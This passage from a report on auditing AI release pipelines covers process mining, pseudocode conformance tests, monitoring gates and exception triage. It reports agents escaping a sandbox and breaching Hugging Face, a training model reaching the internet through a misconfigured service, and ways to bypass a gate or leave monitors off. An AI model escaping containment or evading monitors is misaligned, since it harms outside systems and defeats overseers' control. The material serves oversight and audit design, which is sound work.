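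Many tools draw the process model as a Petri net. As Jans, Lybaert and colleagues explain, a Petri net consists of boxes for tasks, circles called places, and arrows between them. Places can hold tokens. A task can start when each place that leads into it holds a token, and it then removes those tokens and adds new ones to the places that follow. In a net for releasing a model, a token in the place "untested" means the current weights need an evaluation. The evaluation moves the token to "tested", where it must be for sign-off, and fine-tuning moves it back to "untested".

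Token replay runs a recorded history through the net. If a task took place although its token was missing, the software adds the token, counts it as missing and continues. The usual formula for fitness is

f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p),

where m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number left over at the end and p the number produced. By convention, p includes the token that starts the process, and c includes the one that the software removes when the process is complete. The first half of the formula penalises tasks that took place too early, and the second penalises work that the process left unfinished. For version 13 the replay goes as follows, with running totals:

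| Step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in | c | p | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Train | Start | Untested | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Evaluate | Untested | Tested | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Fine-tune | Tested | Untested | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sign off | Tested (empty) | Approved | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Promote | Approved | Released | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| End | Released | – | 6 | 6 | 1 |

One token is left in "untested", so r = 1 and

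f = ½(1 − 1/6) + ½(1 − 1/6) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The positions of the two faulty tokens are more useful than the score. One token was missing from "tested" at sign-off and another remained in "untested" after the release, which together show that the evaluation was skipped. The score looks decent even though the one control that mattered failed. Combining many versions into one score hides such a failure even more. Suppose 396 versions followed the path perfectly, with five tokens produced and five consumed in each, and four had the same defect as version 13. The totals for all 400 would be m = r = 4 and c = p = 2,004, giving a fitness of 0.998. An auditor who reported this figure to the board without listing the four versions would mislead it.

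The result also depends on the net. If its author had forgotten to include fine-tuning, software that skips unknown tasks would check only training, evaluation, sign-off and promotion, and would give version 13 a perfect score of 1.

Alignment-based checking is more advanced than token replay, and *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction* (2025) describes it as the state of the art. An alignment finds the permitted path closest to the recorded one and lists the differences. For version 13, one candidate path adds an evaluation after the fine-tuning, and another removes the fine-tuning. If both changes carry the same penalty, the paths are equally close, and the alignment alone can't determine which is correct. The digests show that the registry promoted the weights that the fine-tuning produced, so the correct path is the one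 that keeps the fine-tuning and adds an evaluation.

### Evidence from purchasing audits

The best-known evidence that these methods help auditors comes from *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014), which used procurement data from a leading global bank. The bank's internal auditors had already examined the same data by conventional means. Using process mining, the researchers found numerous transactions that they considered relevant to an audit and that the internal auditors had not detected. These included payments without approval, violations of the bank's own procedures, and cases where one person had performed tasks that the bank's controls assign to different people.

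Both methods used the same data, so better records can't explain the difference. But the study covered only one bank, the researchers themselves judged what was relevant, and an unapproved payment isn't necessarily fraudulent or mistaken. The researchers recommend process mining as a complement to existing methods.

The earlier study by Jans, Lybaert and colleagues gives an idea of what such a log looks like. They reorganised records from the business software of "Epsilon", an anonymous company among the 20 largest financial institutions in Europe, into a log with seven kinds of event, from creating an order to paying for it. The 402,108 order lines were too many for the researchers' software, so they drew a random sample of 10,000, which contained 62,531 events by 290 people.

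Although the intended process was simple, the sample contained 161 different sequences of events. The five most common covered 82% of the cases, while 69 sequences occurred only once. The researchers used software to derive a process model from those five, and 8,000 of the 10,000 cases conformed to it. The other 20% included the sixth and seventh most common sequences, which complied with company procedures but had been left out to keep the model simple. In 55 cases a payment directly followed the release of an order, but the sequence alone couldn't show whether the invoice had never arrived or had arrived before the release.

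Auditors at the City of Vienna had a similar experience, which Handler and Preslmayr (2023) describe in *Case Study*, a post on the blog of a company that sells process mining software. About 7% of their purchasing cases began with an invoice, and 17% of the orders with invoices had never received a formal release, though the rules permitted this. Handler and Preslmayr tested all 2,550 cases instead of a sample, and found one failure of the "four-eyes" principle, under which a second person must check the first person's work. But some data were missing, and they could not fully answer two of their questions.

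Auditors can therefore expect many unusual paths and few real failures. A speaker in a discussion published by the Conferences on Business Process Management said that conformance checking finds more deviations than anyone can inspect by hand, so auditors have to sample the cases or sort them with partly automated help. The number of different paths can help them decide where to look first. Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, treat a large number as a sign of risk but warn against relying on the count alone. Twenty paths in 100 cases could mean that 81 cases followed the same path and 19 each followed a different one, or that five cases followed each path. In a model registry, the first pattern would suggest a working process with 19 unusual histories to read, and the second would suggest hardly any common process.

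A linked log can show more than the order of events. In *Process Mining of Event Logs*, Chiu and Jans tested a company's controls on a full event log by looking for non-standard paths, people who performed tasks that should have been divided between people, employees involved in several possible violations, and problems in the timestamps. All four tests have obvious counterparts at a model developer. The test for divided tasks, for instance, would show whether the person who ran an evaluation also approved the release.

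### Whether the method carries over to model development

No published study appears to have applied process mining to the logs of a machine learning pipeline. Researchers combining the two have mostly used machine learning within process mining. *Tailoring Machine Learning for Process Mining* (2023), for example, discusses models that clean event logs, detect anomalies and predict how a case will continue.

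Research on auditing machine learning has also done little to link the records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical safeguards in working machine learning systems. The safeguards included audit logs, provenance records and automated release checks, but most covered isolated parts of a model's life. Few connected a model's development history with the people responsible, its behaviour in use and the evidence of compliance. Many studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The review is weak evidence about process mining because its search terms did not include it. The reviewers also often disagreed at first about which full texts to include (kappa was 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

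The bank's results may not carry over fully. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2012) argue in *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* that an event log is valuable because the system records it automatically and independently of the person under audit. A log built from the experiment tracker alone lacks that independence, so the scheduler, the storage service and the registry's server should supply the times and accounts wherever they can.

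Epsilon also had hundreds of thousands of order lines, most of which followed a handful of paths. A developer with 400 promotions a year has far fewer histories for discovery software to analyze, and many of them include repeated rounds of training and evaluation. Conformance checking is less affected because it needs a written process and can test even a single history. To find out what the method adds, a developer could repeat the bank study's design by taking a period that its auditors have already reviewed by hand, checking the same releases with the linked log, and counting what each method missed.

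## Turning safety rules into automated tests

The linked log shows that version 13 of "assistant" reached users with weights that nobody had evaluated. An audit program reports this only if somebody has turned the developer's rule into a test. Developers write their rules for staff, regulators and the public, and leave gaps that a sensible reader fills without noticing. The auditor has to fill these gaps because a program can't.

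### From a commitment to a query

The auditor starts with the written commitment and lists the events it governs. They then state the condition each event must meet, the time limit and the allowed exceptions. Finally, they write a query that returns every event that breaks the rule.

Two commitments that OpenAI published in 2026 are specific enough to try turning into automated tests. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to employees and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) sets a rule for alerts. OpenAI published it a month after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical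 security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

| Step | Safety review between stages | 30-minute alert rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A model needs a safety review to advance | Teams pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem |
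| Events governed | Moves from research to internal deployment, and from there to external deployment | Highest-priority alerts on monitored activity |
| Condition | A finished review covers the model and its safeguards | Staff have shown that the alert is false, or the activity has stopped |
| Time limit | Before the move | 30 minutes |
| Exceptions | None in the wording | None in the wording |
| The query returns | Moves with no earlier review | Alerts with neither outcome after 30 minutes |

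Filling in such a table shows where the rules are ambiguous. For example, it may be unclear whether a model needs another review if staff train it further after its review but before it changes stage. It is also unclear when the clock starts in the alert rule. If the monitoring system raises an alert at 14:00, the page goes out at 14:02 and somebody opens it at 14:10, the deadline could be 14:30, 14:32 or 14:40. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity, so nearly an hour could pass between that point and a pause even if both limits are met.

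The auditor should get written answers from the rule's owner before running the query. Otherwise the auditor's choice of deadline could decide whether a team failed. The answers also need dates, because the query has to test each event against the rule in force at the time. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and for evaluations, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. On August 7 it extended the requirement to all tool use by a newer model, Astra. A query that applied the extension to events in July would report violations of a requirement that was not yet in force.

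What an auditor can test also depends on the verb in each rule. OpenAI "requires" monitoring, "aims" to issue alerts within 30 minutes, "expects" teams to pause, and "may" review its decisions with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders. A missed requirement is a violation. For an aim, the auditor can report how often the company met it. There is nothing to test when the company "may" do something.

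A commitment can also become firmer over time. On September 28, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases (structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks) an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI was requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A query can test this requirement but could not have tested the earlier aspiration.

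### Five tests in pseudocode

The tests below run on the linked log. "Digest" means the digest of the weights, or of the manifest for the whole system if the developer keeps one. A suite is a set of evaluation tasks.

```
TEST 1: the promoted digest has a complete evaluation

for each promotion p:
    for each suite s that the rules required for p.stage at p.time:
        found = evaluations where digest = p.digest
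                            and suite = s
                            and tasks_graded = tasks_in(s)
                            and finished < p.time
        if found is empty:
            report p, s
```

The program counts graded questions because a status of "FINISHED" is weak evidence that an evaluation is complete. If an evaluation crashes after 180 of 200 questions and someone marks the run as finished, a test that checks only the status would pass it. The program has to get the expected number, 200, from the stored test set, because a script that skipped 20 questions might also log a total of 180.

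```
TEST 2: the evaluation came before the approval

for each promotion p:
    d = latest decision where digest = p.digest
                        and stage = p.stage
                        and time < p.time
    if d does not exist or d.outcome is not "approve":
        report p, "no valid approval of this digest"
    else if any required suite has no complete evaluation
            of p.digest that finished before d.time:
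        report p, "approved too early"
```

This test starts from promotions so that it includes those nobody approved. If it instead paired each approval with its evaluation and looked for pairs in the wrong order, an unapproved promotion would form no pair and would appear to pass. The program should take the evaluation's finishing time from the job scheduler, not from the script. Clocks on different machines can disagree by a minute or two, so the program should list a pair as undecided if its times are closer than that.

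```
TEST 3: the approver did not train the model

for each promotion p with a valid approval d:
    trainers = empty set
    for each training run r in the lineage of p.digest,
            back to the last released ancestor:
        add person_behind(r.account) to trainers
    if person_behind(d.account) is unknown or any trainer is unknown:
        report p, "cannot decide"
    else if person_behind(d.account) is in trainers:
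        report p, "approved own work"
```

The developer chooses how far back to search. The full lineage of a large model may include so many researchers that hardly anyone qualified would be left to approve it. Stopping at the last released ancestor limits the search to people who worked on the changes under review. The function `person_behind` looks up an account in the staff directory, which fails for shared accounts such as "release-bot". The test also misses an approver who manages the person who trained the model, unless the rule covers managers and the program can read the organisation chart.

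```
TEST 4: the team repeated its evaluations in time

for each model m in training or use:
    if m has no complete evaluation and m.began > 90 days ago:
        report m, "never evaluated"
    points = complete evaluations of m in order of time,
             followed by the state of m now
    for each neighbouring pair (a, b) in points:
        if b.time - a.time > 90 days
           or b.compute > 2 * a.compute:
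            report m, a, b
```

The invented rule here requires a new evaluation after 90 days or once total training compute has doubled, whichever comes first. Suppose a team evaluates a model on March 1, after 40,000 accelerator-hours of training, and again on May 10, after 85,000. Only 70 days have passed, but the compute limit was 80,000 hours, so the evaluation came 5,000 hours late. The program also adds the model's current state as the final point to check, because otherwise a team that had stopped evaluating would pass. If the team moves to faster chips during training, accelerator-hours are no longer comparable, and the rule should count arithmetic operations instead.

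```
TEST 5: the team cleared the alert or the run stopped in time

for each highest-priority alert a on a covered run:
    deadline = a.paged + 30 minutes
    cleared  = a "false positive" verdict on a exists
               with time <= deadline
    stopped  = the run produced no model output between the deadline
               and the verdict (or now, if there is no verdict)
    if now > deadline and not cleared and not stopped:
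        report a
```

The evidence that a run stopped should come from the servers that produce the model's output, because a ticket marked "paused" shows only that someone reported a pause. If the team takes 45 minutes to clear an alert while the run continues, the test reports a violation even if the alert was false, because the rule covers what the team did before it knew whether the alert was real.

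OpenAI has disclosed some of the times this test needs. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. If the system paged the team when it flagged the breach, the team had 27 minutes left when the review began. To apply the test, an auditor would also need to know when the run stopped or when the team cleared the alert.

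OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new safeguards. The safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood.

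Test 5 gives a perfect result if someone switches the monitor off overnight, because there are no alerts. It therefore needs a second query that lists every covered run with a period in which the monitor recorded nothing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored, which could tempt a hurried team to leave it off.

### Version 13 again

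Test 1 searches for a complete evaluation of e7c2…, the digest that the registry promoted on Friday at 11:00. Wednesday's evaluation was of a different digest, a41f…, so the test finds no match and the program reports the promotion.

Test 2 looks for a decision on e7c2… and finds none, because Lindqvist's ticket gave only the name "assistant". It reports that there is no valid approval of this digest. If many tickets lack digests, the programmer may be tempted to match approvals by name to get rid of the exceptions. The program would then accept Lindqvist's sign-off at 10:15, look for an evaluation of e7c2… before 10:15, find none and report that the approval came too early. The failure disappears only if the program matches evaluations by name as well:

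| How the program matches records | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and approvals by digest | Exception | Exception: no valid approval |
| Evaluations by digest, approvals by name | Exception | Exception: approved too early |
| Evaluations and approvals by name | Pass | Pass |

The tests catch different problems. Suppose Moreau had noticed the fine-tuning on Friday morning and finished a quick evaluation of e7c2… at 10:40. Test 1 would then pass, but Test 2 would still report the release because Lindqvist approved it 25 minutes before the scores existed.

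One skipped evaluation currently causes exceptions in two tests, and a developer with dozens of tests would see far more of these duplicates. Alles, Brennan and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls*, met this problem in a continuous auditing pilot with the IT audit department of Siemens, the German engineering company. They identified managing alarms and preventing alarm floods as critical tasks. Their solution arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and routed each one according to people's roles. For version 13, a hierarchy could put "approved too early" under the missing evaluation, so that the release manager gets one alarm instead of two. The missing digest on the ticket is a separate fault, and its alarm should go to whoever runs the ticketing system.

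Siemens later planned to monitor controls on a much larger scale. According to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008), a project Siemens announced that July would draw data from 1,300 business systems in 190 countries. An executive at ACL, an audit software company, said continuous monitoring might have prevented Siemens's corruption scandal. His company stood to benefit from the claim, and the project had only just begun.

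### Which rules a query can decide

All five tests come from rules with a definite event and a definite condition, but many safety commitments have neither. Most of the examples in the table come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on May 28, 2026, to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

| Kind | Rule, in short | What a query can do |
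|---|---|---|
| A query can decide | Assess the framework at least every 12 months | Compare the dates of the assessments |
| A query can decide | Decide every six months whether to update the report on each of the most capable models | Compare the dates of the decisions |
| A query can decide | Link every agentic research job to an approved safety case | List jobs without a link |
| Needs a proxy | Hold a safety review before a model changes stage | Find a review record with the right digest and date |
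| Needs a proxy | Limit access to unreleased models' parameters to authorised staff | Compare accounts in the access log with the authorised list |
| Needs a proxy | Document why the remaining risks are acceptable | Find the document and its date |
| Needs judgement | Update a model's report if something materially undermines the case for accepting its risks | List events that might qualify |
| Needs judgement | Do not deploy a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Check who decided, when, and with what advice |

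A rule that sets dates can still depend on judgment. OpenAI has to decide every six months whether to update a model's report, but it can decide against an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A month later, a query can test the second reason by checking whether the more capable model came out. Plans slip, so one missed release proves little, but an auditor should ask about a team that gives this reason three times in a row.

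A proxy is a recorded fact used as evidence of something the log can't show. A review record is a proxy for a review, but it becomes less reliable once staff learn that the query checks only for the record. The auditor can strengthen the proxy by adding facts that are harder to supply without doing the work, such as whether the reviewer's account opened the evaluation results before the sign-off, according to the access log. If it didn't, the program should flag the sign-off for a person to judge, because the reviewer may have seen the scores in a meeting. Some prohibitions also need a proxy. To test a rule against rewarding a model for its chain of thought, an auditor has to search the training settings.

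The phrase "sufficiently minimized" comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's older policy on severe risks. No query can decide what is sufficient. But the policy also has the Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversee those decisions. A program can check that a recommendation came before the decision, and the decision before deployment. It can also list the releases for which leaders rejected the advice. Those releases break no rule, but an auditor should read about them first.

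People can agree on what was released and still disagree about whether the release broke a commitment. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, and that the company rejected the claim. If a developer and its critics read a rule differently, each can write a query that correctly tests their own reading and get opposite answers. An audit report should state the interpretation of the rule that each test uses.

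The audit report should also state how many rules a query can decide, how many are tested only by proxy, and how many have no automated test. Suppose a developer has 40 rules, and queries can decide 12 of them and proxies cover another 15. A report that "all automated tests passed" doesn't cover the other 13, which probably include the rules that matter most. The auditor has to examine those by hand or state that nobody did.

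### Gates and tests after the event

A developer could use tests 1 to 3 as a gate by checking the same conditions before a promotion takes effect. A gate would have stopped version 13 at 11:00 on Friday, whereas a test at midnight would have found it after 13 hours of use. Test 5 has to run on a schedule instead, because when a team does nothing about an alert, there is no request to block.

The best-documented gate at an AI developer is one that OpenAI announced in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and stops model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. According to Raj, a research job first gets an identifier from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a monitoring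 system or a person has stopped the job, the engine rejects further requests. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the engines reuse recent responses from Control Room to cope with the number of requests. Under the 30-minute rule, a team that decides to pause after 29 minutes and 50 seconds might not stop the model's output until 25 seconds past the deadline. The rule therefore has to specify whether the deadline applies to the decision or to the last output.

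OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because every request must pass through a few uniform paths there, while research code is scattered across many teams and changes often. This also makes auditing easier, since an auditor can examine one gate instead of hundreds of training scripts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research program can keep running after a stop but gets no more output from the model.

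A gate also needs a rule for when it breaks down. It can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, stopping everything until it works again. Control Room fails closed, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, says this already applied to research on frontier models and was due to cover the rest within days. An auditor would want the exact date of the change for each cluster, because an outage before that date could have let unchecked work through.

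Bypass is the harder problem, because a gate records only the requests that reach it. If an engineer copies a weights file to a spare server and starts the model by hand, the gate's log shows no violation. A later test can find the copy by reconciling the log with independent records, as with the tracker. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem, since The Insider reports that the company constantly checks for models running outside Control Room.

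Later tests can also find problems that the gate missed. An engineer may use an emergency override and never complete the missing evaluation, or someone may replace the weights file after the check but before the serving software loads it. The gate may also check only that a job links to an approved safety case, even if that safety case covers a different model or assumes that the job has no network access when it does. An auditor can find these mismatches by comparing the scope of the safety case with the job's actual settings.

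The auditor should write the later test separately from the release gate. If both use the same faulty function to find required evaluations, the gate can approve a release that is missing one of them, and the test will then pass the same release.

So far, OpenAI is the main source on how well its gate works. CIOL noted that the company had not published independent results, the number of jobs Control Room had stopped, or figures on false alerts.

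### Policy as code and certification

Developers who build gates increasingly use policy as code, which means writing the rules in separate files, in a language that a program called a policy engine can evaluate. The best-known engine is Open Policy Agent, whose rule language is Rego. When somebody asks to promote a model, the pipeline sends the engine the digest, stage, evaluations and approvals as structured data. The engine applies the rules and returns "allow" or "deny", preferably with reasons.

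The main benefit for an auditor is a history of the rules. Engineers keep the rule files under version control, so the auditor can see which rules applied on any date, who changed them and who reviewed the change. If someone lowered the required number of graded tasks from 200 to 150 the day before a release, the history would include the account that made the change and the time. If a threshold is kept in a script on a researcher's machine, others may never learn that it changed.

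Nirujan and colleagues' review of 44 studies describes several designs for turning safety rules into automated tests. Butt and colleagues' design checks rules at each stage from data preparation to operation, blocks a model's promotion if the evidence is insufficient, and keeps the results as signed records. Nweke and Yeng link each legal obligation to a control, the control to a check that a program can run, and the check to the evidence it produces. An auditor can then start from a clause in the law and find its test, or discover that it has none. Eraganeni's framework varies the requirements with risk, so a high-risk model needs human approval while a low-risk one can go through a lighter process. Because someone has to assign the risk level, an auditor should test for models whose level dropped shortly before promotion.

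These designs check rules automatically, but a person usually still has to translate each rule into code. Nirujan and colleagues call this difficulty the "policy-to-code gap". A principle such as fairness or human oversight doesn't specify what to measure or which value should block a release, so two engineers may encode it differently. The code can also fall out of date when the policy, the model or the law changes.

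A language model asked to judge the vaguer rules can be inconsistent. Bena and colleagues, whose work is in the review, found that such a judge can change its verdict when the prompts and examples are reordered, so an unchanged release could pass one test run and fail the next. A developer using a language model this way should at least log its version, the full prompt and the verdict, and repeat each judgement several times in different orders.

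*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, connects automated checking to certification. The developer first derives measurable quality requirements from the risks of a particular system, then sets up the monitoring. Software collects evidence from the pipeline, including datasets, model parameters, evaluation outcomes and measures of robustness. A common interface passes this evidence to outside auditors, who continuously assess it against the requirements and send their reports to an authority that issues or revokes the certificate.

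According to Fraunhofer FOKUS, traditional audits take place every six to twelve months. A model can change many times in that period while its certificate stays the same. Continuous assessment should shorten the interval, and someone other than the developer decides the verdict. But the evidence Fraunhofer FOKUS lists mostly concerns the quality of the model. A certificate based on robustness scores would not show whether Lindqvist approved the right weights, unless the requirements also included tests like the five above. Fraunhofer FOKUS describes the procedure but reports no trial results.

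### How much of this anyone has tried

That fits the shortage of realistic tests among the 44 studies. Nirujan and colleagues call for long-term research on how reliable these mechanisms are and what they cost to maintain. Among the studies they class under audit and compliance, 13 dealt with deployment, eight with training and none with data labelling. Few of the 44 gave a concrete way to assign responsibility to people or build human decisions into the workflow, and tests 2 and 3 depend on this.

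The review reports that Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source code repositories and found that developers had adopted lightweight experiment trackers much more widely than tools for orchestrating a whole pipeline or validating models after deployment. Nirujan and colleagues explain that engineers readily adopt tools that help them immediately and resist those that force them to restructure a pipeline. If the same holds at the largest AI companies, run records will often exist before any gate does. Starting with a test after the event would then take less work, because the test only needs to read those records.

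Auditors can measure how well a developer's tests work by planting known violations in a copy of a month's logs and counting how many the program reports. They might swap a digest after an evaluation, delete an approval, move a finishing time past the sign-off, or let an alert run to 31 minutes. If the program finds 18 of 20 planted violations, the two misses show which line to fix. Engineers can also test the search for bypasses by trying to start a model on a separate test cluster without going through the gate. Planted cases cover only the failures that somebody thought of, so the auditors should add a new one each time an investigation finds a deviation the program missed.

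## How often to test and what to do with exceptions

A program that finds 18 of 20 planted violations can still fail in use if it runs too rarely or flags so many harmless cases that people stop reading its reports. An audit team can check for both problems with arithmetic before it writes any code.

### Testing a sample and testing every case

If violations occur at rate p and an auditor draws n cases at random from a large number, the sample contains at least one violation with probability

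1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Each case is clean with probability 1 − p, so (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n are clean. The table gives the chance of finding at least one violation:

| Cases drawn | p = 1% | p = 0.5% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 12% | 2% |
| 60 | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |

For the developer that skipped four evaluations in 400 promotions, the formula gives 22% for a sample of 25, and the exact figure is 23%. They differ because the formula does not adjust for each draw leaving fewer cases to choose from.

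If an auditor draws 60 of the 400 promotions and finds nothing wrong, about 18 releases could still lack an evaluation, because a sample of that size would miss all 18 about one time in twenty. Sampling is far better for finding a fault that recurs across thousands of training episodes, as in Anthropic's accidental exposure of its models' reasoning text to training rewards, than for finding one missed evaluation. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad release, the auditor has to examine 95% of the releases.

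Testing every case removes sampling error, but errors in the data and the rule remain. Suppose 97% of promotions reach the log and the rule recognises 95% of the violations among them. A full test finds about 92% of all violations, and repeating it on the same records with the same rule gives the same result. If the program matched evaluations by name, version 13 of "assistant" would pass every nightly test. An auditor who drew it in a sample of 25 and computed the digest of the released file would find the problem, so a small manual sample is still useful alongside the full test.

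### How many flags are real

Suppose a large developer makes 10,000 promotions a year, many of them automatic, and 0.5% break a rule. The test catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the clean cases. The expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Clean promotions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

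The auditor gets about 48 true exceptions and 199 false ones. Only about one flag in five is real, even with a false-alarm rate of just 2%, because there are almost 200 clean promotions for every violation. At the developer with 400 promotions, the same rates would produce about two true exceptions and eight false ones a year, which one person could investigate in a few days.

Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 30 tests that each independently flag 2% of clean promotions, a clean promotion has a 45% chance of being flagged at least once. In its 2015 guide, the IIA warns auditors against automating every step of an existing audit program and recommends fewer tests, tied to the main control objectives.

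The obvious response is to tighten the test so that it flags fewer clean cases. In Test 2, which checks that the evaluation finished before the approval, a programmer could ignore any overlap of less than ten minutes. This would remove exceptions caused by inaccurate clocks, but it would also pass a reviewer who signed off eight minutes before the scores existed. The invented figures below show the exchange for the 10,000 promotions:

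| Version of the test | Violations caught | Clean cases flagged | True exceptions | False exceptions | Share that are real | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 99% | 6% | 49.5 | 597 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Original | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 199 | 19% | 2.5 |
| Tighter | 80% | 0.5% | 40 | 50 | 45% | 10 |

At half an hour per exception, the tighter version saves about 75 hours of work on false exceptions but misses 7.5 more violations. Saving ten hours for each additional missed violation isn't worthwhile if one of them could be the release of a dangerous model. Better data can reduce false exceptions without missing more violations. If 150 of the 199 false exceptions arise because approval tickets lack a digest, having the ticketing system fill it in would raise the share of real exceptions to about half, and the test would still catch 95% of violations.

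Violations that a test misses don't appear in its list of exceptions, so the auditor has to look for them among the cases that passed. OpenAI does this when it monitors its models' behaviour. Lightweight classifiers first screen the models' internal activity, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of what they clear to the next stage of review. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*, the company does so because it is still evaluating whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

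A 5% sample of the promotions that passed is unlikely to catch individual failures. With 2.5 missed violations among those promotions, the sample has about a 12% chance of including any of them. But it can reveal a broken test. If a programming error cut the share of violations caught from 95% to 50%, the test would miss 25 violations, and the sample would have a 72% chance of including at least one.

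### Overload and ranking

In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have struggled with excessive exceptions for about 30 years. They argue that overload helps explain why few organisations use continuous auditing. When auditors can't investigate what the system flags, testing every case loses its economic value, and organisations go back to testing samples or switch the system off. They attribute the problem to the rarity of real errors and the fixed rules most systems use. An auditor who raises a payment threshold from $50,000 to $75,000 can't predict how many exceptions will remain without running the system again.

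Too many exceptions may be less of a problem in an audit of a model pipeline. Svanberg and colleagues point out that tests of controls usually produce fewer exceptions than searches for errors in what may be millions of individual transactions. The IIA expects many flags at first, then less work as auditors refine the tests and the controls improve. But an audit team with 246 exceptions still has to choose which to investigate first.

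One approach gives each exception a suspicion score. Li, Chan and Kogan (2016), in *Exception prioritization in the continuous auditing environment*, used belief functions, a way of combining evidence from several sources. In the simplest case, if one broken rule gives 0.4 support to the suspicion of a real error and an independent one gives 0.5, the combined support is

1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

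Their system also revised its scores as it learned. Svanberg and colleagues accept that it ranked exceptions better than random selection, but object that it is complex to set up and must be adapted to each organisation. The independence condition also matters for model releases. Version 13 set off both Test 1 and Test 2 partly because of one skipped evaluation, so treating the two results as independent evidence would count the skipped evaluation twice.

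Issa and Kogan (2014), in *A predictive ordered logistic regression model as a tool for quality review*, used a statistical model to identify internal auditors' risk assessments that departed from the usual pattern, so that supervisors could review the most suspicious first. These assessments resemble sign-offs, and a developer with enough past decisions could rank model approvals the same way. An approval would go to the top of the list if reviewers had usually rejected models with similar scores.

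Svanberg and colleagues describe the most concrete result, from a study by Rozario and Issa. In the internal audit department of an American county, Rozario and Issa ranked possible duplicate payments using weights chosen by experts. By checking the top 15% of the exceptions, auditors could find about 57% to 75% of the errors, four to five times as many as a random 15% would contain on average. This success depended on the local experts choosing good indicators and weights.

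Ranking can't justify leaving the rest unopened when each one may be an unevaluated model. In the example with 10,000 promotions, the top 15% is 37 exceptions. Even a perfect ranking would leave ten or eleven real violations in the remainder. For the controls that matter most, the ranking should determine only the order of investigation. A simple version multiplies the chance that an exception is real by the harm if it is:

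| Exception (invented) | Chance it is real | Harm, 0 to 100 | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, no evaluation of its digest | 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| Public model, approval ticket lacks a digest | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Small internal test model, evaluation a day late | 0.80 | 5 | 4 |

The exception most likely to be real comes last here because it matters least.

Svanberg and colleagues propose replacing fixed rules with machine learning. Their algorithm gives each record a probability of being wrong, and auditors investigate the records above a threshold they choose. They can see from past data how many exceptions each threshold would produce and how many real errors it would miss. The researchers developed the method at the Swedish agency that administers government employees' pensions. About 5% of the records in the dataset contained errors.

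The method needs far more failures than most model developers will have. Svanberg and colleagues require at least 1,000 labelled errors and an error rate above 1%, and advise against the method below 0.5%. A developer with four violations a year would need 250 years to collect 1,000. At 50 a year it would need 20 years, and the error rate in the example is only 0.5%. The researchers consider fixed rules suitable when there are fewer than 500 exceptions, the patterns are simple, or the regulations have explicit criteria. Most tests of release controls meet at least one of these conditions.

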